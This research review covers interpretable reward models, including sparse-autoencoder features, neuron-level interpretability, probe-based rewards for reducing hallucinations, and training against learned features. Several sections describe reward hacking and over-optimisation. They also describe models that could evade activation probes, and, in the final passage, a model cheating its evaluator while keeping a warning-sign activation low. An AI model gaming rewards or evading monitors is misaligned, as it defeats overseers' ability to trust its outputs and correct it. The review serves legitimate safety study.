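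The selected directions did have an advantage when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter a chatbot's training data. The chatbot scored 79.9% on SafeRLHF after filtering with the reward model that used the selected directions, compared with 78.7% for the one that used the whole representation. The gains on the other two tests were 0.9 and 0.3 points. Four other reward models gave similar results, with two slightly ahead of SparseRM on red-teaming and all four slightly behind on the other tests.

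### Reading features from an existing reward model

Developers may prefer to inspect a reward model they already have. An ordinary reward model computes r = w·h plus a constant, where h is its final vector for the answer. If an autoencoder reconstructs h as a sum of feature directions, substituting this sum gives

r ≈ Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + constant.

The inner product w·dᵢ is therefore the weight that the reward model already gives to feature i. If the feature for praising the user has a weight of 0.5, an activation of 2 adds one point to an answer's reward. The formula is approximate because the autoencoder does not reconstruct h perfectly, and the part it misses can still affect the reward.

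*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that includes this calculation, but Nadaf had not yet run it on a trained autoencoder. Nadaf did test the same approach on larger parts of two reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork. Each model has 32 layers with two components per layer, and each component adds a vector to the final representation. Nadaf computed how much reward each component added directly, then replaced the component's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one and measured how much the reward changed.

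The two measurements disagreed, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the last layer made the largest direct contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the first layer's activity caused the largest change, 30.3 points, and every later layer depends on that layer's output. Other parts of the network can also compensate when a component changes.

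Nadaf tested only three pairs of answers per model, and examined whole components rather than sparse features. Still, the same problem could affect any feature found in the middle of a network. The feature's direct weight does not include its influence on later computations, which only an intervention can measure. SARM largely avoids this problem because its features feed straight into the reward.

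### Names that fit only part of a feature

WIMHF's test of names is useful but lenient. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a name can pass with a correlation of about 0.18 between the judge's answers and the feature's activation, which accounts for only 3% of the variation in activation. This correlation, called fidelity, averaged 0.33, and on average 19.6 of the 32 features passed. Even a perfect name would score below 1, because the judge can give only three answers while activations vary continuously. But many names clearly describe only part of what activates their feature.

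Sparsity did make the features easier to name. Movva and colleagues repeated the process with the 32 embedding dimensions that varied most, and with 32 principal components, which are the directions along which the data vary most. Only 12.7 of the embedding dimensions and 4.9 of the principal components passed. Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project also rated 47 of the most predictive features and found all the names clear, though their ratings don't show whether the names are accurate.

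SARM includes examples of feature names that the activating texts don't fully support. GPT-4o named one feature for ethical considerations, but the texts that activate it include a routine offer to answer further questions. Another feature supposedly concerns derogatory, offensive or illegal content. It activates on a mild joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar, and on advice to live frugally and use aliases, yet GPT-4o reported "no significant deviations" from the theme. Someone who increased the penalty on this feature to discourage crime might also penalise jokes.

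Movva and colleagues recommend treating a feature's name as a starting point and reading examples across the feature's whole range. Reading these examples is manageable for 32 features but not for 65,536.

### Correlation and cause

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt, so annotators may have disliked these answers for going off topic.

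This is the omitted-feature problem again, because each regression includes only one feature and length. A model that learned from these data might avoid sustainability even when the user asks about it.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which features cause people's choices, and point out that a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal. The regression weights are therefore more useful for predicting what a reward model will learn than for finding out what people want. Researchers could test whether mentioning sustainability itself affects people's choices by asking them to compare versions of an answer that differ only in that mention.

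Interventions can at least show which features matter to a trained model. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two Gemma chatbots and trained a small network to raise or lower their sparse features so that the chatbots fitted preference data. In the smaller chatbot, the network increased the share of active features related to style and formatting by 155% and cut the share related to subjects such as ethics and honesty by 44%. The researchers then switched off the network's changes to one group at a time. The preference loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without the style changes, but only to 2.63 without the ethics and honesty changes.

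Style features evidently accounted for most of the fit to these data. That result depends on the features' automated descriptions, though, because a program used them to sort the features into groups. Its agreement with manual sorting was only moderate to good. The features may also be less separate than their descriptions suggest. In the larger chatbot, the same kind of steering reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 76% to zero, whereas ordinary preference training had left accuracy intact.

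### Finished answers mistaken for good reasoning

A feature can also separate good answers from bad ones for a trivial reason. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on these solutions, hoping to find features of good reasoning.

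The method's apparent early success came from selecting the features that best distinguished the two groups and then measuring the separation on the same data. The researchers used the silhouette score, which is near 1 for distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.79 on the selected features but only 0.005 on all the features.

The selected features also mostly reflected whether a solution was finished. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. A simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUC of 0.75 on new examples. Length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section alone gave an AUC of about 0.70, though that estimate was imprecise. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate good solutions from bad ones at all.

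Nagilla and colleagues used automatically computed rewards, so their result does not show that human preference data have the same fault. With either kind of data, though, researchers should check whether length, formatting and completeness predict the choices as well as a feature does before calling that feature "careful reasoning". WIMHF controls for length but not for formatting or completeness.

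In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) discuss evidence that sparse autoencoders and other methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, so a feature can have a convincing name without reflecting anything the network learned. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. Meloux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. WIMHF does this in places, for example by comparing active features with random inactive ones.

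### Features that change between runs

An autoencoder starts from random numbers, and different starting points can lead to different feature lists that reconstruct the data about equally well. One run might produce a single feature for refusals, while another produces separate features for refusing violence and refusing insults. Both lists could be accurate, but a developer who adjusted the weight on a refusal feature would change different answers depending on the list.

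Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF with different random seeds and matched each feature to the one with the most similar name in the other run. They report that most features had a close counterpart, and give five examples. One pairs asking for clarification with asking clarifying questions, which are clearly the same feature. Another pairs questioning the user's motives with not addressing the request, which is much broader.

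They also repeated the analysis with a different embedding model. Most of the examples again agreed, but one match paired withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act with giving a brief answer that lacked detail. Rewarding the first more could make a chatbot safer, but rewarding the second more would make it less helpful.

The evidence for stability is limited to a few examples from one data set. Matching features by name is also flawed because every feature has a nearest name in the other run, however poor the match. A stronger test would run both autoencoders on the same pairs of answers and report how many features in one have a counterpart in the other with closely correlated activations.

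### The return to individual neurons

A network's own neurons, the hidden units in its feed-forward layers, might be a more stable set of features because they stay the same however often someone analyses the model. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts together.

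Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons gave as sparse a set of features as autoencoders did. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs.

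On this account, many apparently mixed neurons grew from one concept. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in sequence. The 90% figure is rough because, as Cammarata explains, it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one function.

Earlier researchers may also have focused too much on what activates neurons and too little on what neurons add to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, studied both. One neuron responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at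 once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Even if each neuron is readable, a model may use too many of them for anyone to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argued that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one test, a model kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 available neurons in each layer for each piece of text, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

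Practical results so far are mixed. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with selected neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

None of these studies examined what a reward model rewards, but the calculation in reward-lens would also work for neurons. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the model's representation, so its direct weight in the reward is the inner product of w with that vector. This requires no autoencoder, so the results would not vary between runs and there would be no reconstruction error, though the direct weight would still miss the neuron's influence on later layers. Neurons also cannot explain why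 annotators prefer some answers to others. Even with a perfectly readable neuron for Markdown headings, we would still not know whether people like headings or the well-organised answers that tend to have them.

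## Training a model against learned features

A chatbot trained to increase a learned feature can start to produce responses unlike those in which the feature predicted approval. The robot arm that learned to spin had the same problem.

Suppose approval of an answer is 2a − a², where a measures how apologetic the answer is. Approval rises until a = 1 and then falls. If the answers in the training data range evenly from 0 to 0.5, the best straight-line fit has a slope of 1.5 and is never off by more than about 0.04. A chatbot that maximises this feature will go far beyond 0.5. At a = 3, the line predicts about 4.5, while true approval is −3. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers with apologies. The chatbot exploited this until its training collapsed.

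Random errors matter too, because a search for high scores favours answers whose errors raise their scores. Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's draft answers and a feature's error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the feature's score is their sum. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts then scores 2.5 on average, but only half of that is quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that real reward models behave much like this. They trained small reward models on choices made by a much larger "gold" model, which stood in for people. A formula that treats optimisation as picking among normally distributed options using noisy comparisons fit the results with an R² of 97% to 99%.

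In this simple case quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. In other cases it can fall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, summarises a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which found that optimising an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the gold score. This happened with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" for high scores without matching quality. Another common name is "over-optimisation".

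A further weakness of features read from a model's own activations is that training changes those activations. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that the same answer produced significantly different activations at different points in training.

### Probes as the reward

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's internal activations. Researchers have mostly used probes to monitor or steer models. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used them as the reward in Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model states as fact. Checking such a claim usually takes a web search, which is expensive to repeat millions of times. But a model's activations can contain information about whether a claim is true that the model fails to express in words.

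The researchers first had Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, write long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, picked out nearly 5 million checkable claims and looked them up. It found support for 65% and judged 23% unsupported. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded about 659,000 of these attempts. Only 15% of the attempted corrections fixed the error. The researchers used Gemini's labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations, so each probe's meaning was set in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features are named after it has been trained.

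Reinforcement learning then repeats five steps:

1. The model writes long answers to a batch of questions.
2. One probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false. The method flags claims with a probability of at least 0.7.
3. In a separate context, the model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and writes a response. It makes 32 attempts per claim.
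4. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions, by estimating the probability that the attempt resolves the false claim.
5. The update makes attempts that scored above the average for their claim more likely.

After training, the first two probes can monitor the model's answers. When they flag a claim, the model writes a repair, and software can insert it into the answer before the model continues. In one test, the model stated that the European Commission had blocked a deal between Siemens and Alstom in 2005. It then added that it was not aware of any such decision in that year. (The real one came in 2019.)

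### Why the probes read a frozen copy

During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new model's text, so the new model can change its score only by changing its text. If the probes read the new model's own activations, it could raise its reward by changing those activations while its text stayed just as false.

However, the frozen copy cannot detect differences in reasoning that leave the text unchanged, because identical text always produces identical activations in it. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) points out that different internal reasoning can produce indistinguishable text and so earn the same reward. It proposes a small reward model that scores attention patterns inside the network.

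*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) fits a probe to the activations of the model being trained, but refits it at every step and uses it only to predict the reward. The algorithm compares the actual reward with this prediction, so the model gains nothing by inflating the prediction.

A model can still exploit a frozen probe through its text. The correction probe learned only to recognise whether a repair resolves a false claim, so optimising for its score could sacrifice qualities it doesn't measure, such as clarity and relevance. The frozen Gemma therefore also judges each attempt in words. Attempts that are illegible or too long get −0.2. Attempts get zero if they are vague, mention the training set-up (for example "the grader"), or don't perform the action the model chose. The rest get the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95.

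Because retractions are easier than corrections, Prasad and colleagues also capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 and added a variable penalty to keep the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions. The difference in difficulty showed in the early results. After 60 updates, the model properly retracted 50% of the false claims that the monitor caught and corrected less than 3%. By update 96, it retracted 21% and corrected 10%.

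### Results on Gemma

The original model made about 17.5 false claims per test answer. The table shows how much each set-up reduced that number after 360 updates.

| Set-up | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|
| Trained model without the monitor | 10% |
| Trained model with the monitor, repairs listed separately | 31% |
| Original model with the monitor, repairs inserted | 31% |
| Model fine-tuned on the probes' training data, with the monitor, repairs inserted | 39% |
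| Trained model with the monitor, repairs inserted | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 repairs | 58% |

The 58% has three sources. Ten points come from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, even though training rewarded only its repairs. Another 35 points come from the model making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after a repair is inserted. The last 13 points come from the repairs themselves, after subtracting the true claims that the model wrongly changed or withdrew.

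48 of the 58 points depend on running the monitor while the model writes. The original model already reaches 31% with the monitor and inserted repairs, so reinforcement learning and the choice among 32 repairs add about 27 points. A retraction also counts as a success. Of the false claims the monitor caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewards from Gemini would have cost $344,064 over the first 300 updates, about 90 times the $3,818 for the probes. The Gemini figure is probably too low because it covers only search fees, but the probes' figure leaves out the labels used to train them. At the same price of $35 per thousand searches, grading 659,000 repairs would cost about $23,000. Including that cost reduces the ratio to roughly 13 for a single run, though later runs could reuse the probes.

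Having Gemma rate the repairs itself also took little compute, but worked less well than using the probes. When the original model wrote 256 repairs for each caught claim, choosing among them with the probes resolved 34% of the claims, compared with 22% when choosing by Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, training on those ratings made the model hallucinate more.

The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before training (63.4 against 63.6), so its improvement did not come from making fewer claims. Its scores on standard benchmarks were also similar. However, inserted repairs derailed about 3% of answers. In one, the model wrote that it had never heard of the Supreme Court case in the question, then alternated between discussing the case and denying knowledge of it.

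### Whether the probes stayed accurate

Without inserted repairs, 88% of the claims the monitor flagged in the trained model's answers were false, and the monitor caught 61% of all false claims. The figures for the original model were about 90% and 62%, so the monitor hardly deteriorated. But training never rewarded the model for changing the monitor's output, so this is only weak evidence about over-optimisation.

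The probes that supplied the reward also selected equally good repairs whether they were run on the trained model or the frozen copy. Gemini accepted about 55% of their selections in both cases, so the frozen copy is not needed after training. This result, too, is weak evidence against evasion, because training did not reward the model for altering its activations.

Gemini's verdicts on the repairs are better evidence. When the model had one attempt per claim, the share of caught false claims that it properly corrected or retracted rose from 17% to 52% during training. If the model had mainly learned to evade the probes, Gemini should have rejected more of its repairs. But Gemini also supplied the probes' labels, so this comparison would miss any errors that Gemini and the probes have in common. The researchers checked more than 500 labels by hand to reduce that risk. They acknowledge that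 with further optimisation, evading the probes might become easier than learning the behaviour.

Training did make the model more likely to abandon true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged. The original model maintained these claims 37% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. Maintaining a claim earned no reward, and the reward had no feature for whether a flagged claim was true. The monitor raised only about one false alarm per answer, and the 58% already accounts for the resulting errors. With a less accurate monitor, the same reward would teach the model to abandon many more true claims.

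### Restricting the feature space

Another defence limits the features that a reward model can learn. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) presents InfoRM, which compresses each answer's representation to filter out information irrelevant to preferences. InfoRM then treats compressed representations that are unusually far from the norm as possible signs of reward hacking.

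*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* imposes a different restriction. Its reward is

r = θ·Φ,

where θ says how active each factor is in an answer and Φ contains the weights that all answers share. Neither can be negative, and the training objective pushes most of both towards zero. Each answer should then activate only a few factors, and factors that don't help across the whole data set should lose their weight. The model learns probability distributions over θ and Φ, which are meant to make it less confident about noisy preferences.

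The researchers tested it on pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for theirs. Accuracy on these pairs rose only about 2.7 points from a baseline of roughly 34%, so the model still did worse than guessing. Lamparth and colleagues showed that one can't tell from measurements on fixed answers whether a bias will move elsewhere once a chatbot trains on the reward.

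A best-of-n experiment comes closest to comparing interpretable and black-box reward models under optimisation. Each reward model picked from up to 405 answers per prompt, and a separate gold reward model scored the picks. With answers from the small model Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary reward model gave its own picks the highest scores, while the gold model rated those picks lowest. The non-negative model's scores remained consistent with the gold model's. The paper shows these results only as curves. Judging by its name, the gold model was also trained on the same collection of preferences as the other models, so a bias in that collection would not show up as reward hacking.

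The team also used the non-negative reward to train two chatbots with reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained Llama model in 50% of comparisons and the original in 22%, with ties in the rest. Two human experts compared 50 pairs and on average preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the original 31%. For these chatbots, the paper compares the method with a black-box reward only on eight standard benchmarks. One chatbot scored 7.4 points higher than its counterpart trained with what appears to be the standard Skywork reward model, and the other scored 0.5 points lower. The paper states gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the two starting models, but its printed averages for those models don't match its own columns. Recalculated, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points.

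These results don't show that being able to name the factors prevents reward hacking, because GPT-5 named them after training. Any protection came from the restrictions on the model. Those restrictions can also do harm. Because nothing in the reward can be negative, the factor that responds to needless refusals raises an answer's score whenever it is active, and its weight is among the 20 largest.

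Readable reasoning does not guarantee protection either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring an answer. On validation tasks, these models consistently beat versions that give only a verdict, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses once a chatbot trains against them.

### Which features grow during training

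Developers can also track how reinforcement learning changes a model's features. Training a separate sparse autoencoder for each stage would produce different feature lists. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a single autoencoder on activations from all stages, then froze it and measured how each feature's average activation changed.

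The main experiment followed a small Qwen model through 600 steps of training on mathematics problems. The model received a reward only if its answer was correct and appeared inside a required marker. The features that grew the most were those that responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Features for connecting text and for the objects and units in a problem shrank. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 steps.

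Much of the apparent progress in mathematics came from a change in answer format. The share of answers that were correct and properly marked rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Du and colleagues then added the directions of the growing features to the original model's activations, without reinforcement learning. This raised the two figures to 19.2% and 33.3%, so the formatting features were enough to reproduce the effect. A further 2,000 training steps did improve the mathematics, raising accuracy in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

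The reward in this study came from a program that checked answers, so the study doesn't test a learned reward, but it does show how quickly a model can pick up the easiest part of what a reward measures. In another run, the model's responses to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, often leaving little more than a marked answer, while the reward stayed high. On new problems it still wrote solutions of normal length, and its features for arithmetic remained stable. Anyone who monitored only those features would have missed the shortcut. The autoencoder also failed to reconstruct just over half of the variation in the activations, and changes in that part would not appear in the results.

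Other features can track reward hacking more directly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) measured three concept directions in a model's activations as it learned to cheat its evaluator. Activation along the direction for taking shortcuts closely followed the rate of cheating, and it was higher in cheating attempts than in honest ones, correct or incorrect. Activation along the directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed the cheating less consistently. If developers penalized the shortcut activation in the reward, the model could learn to keep it low while still cheating, and the developers could no longer use it as a warning sign.
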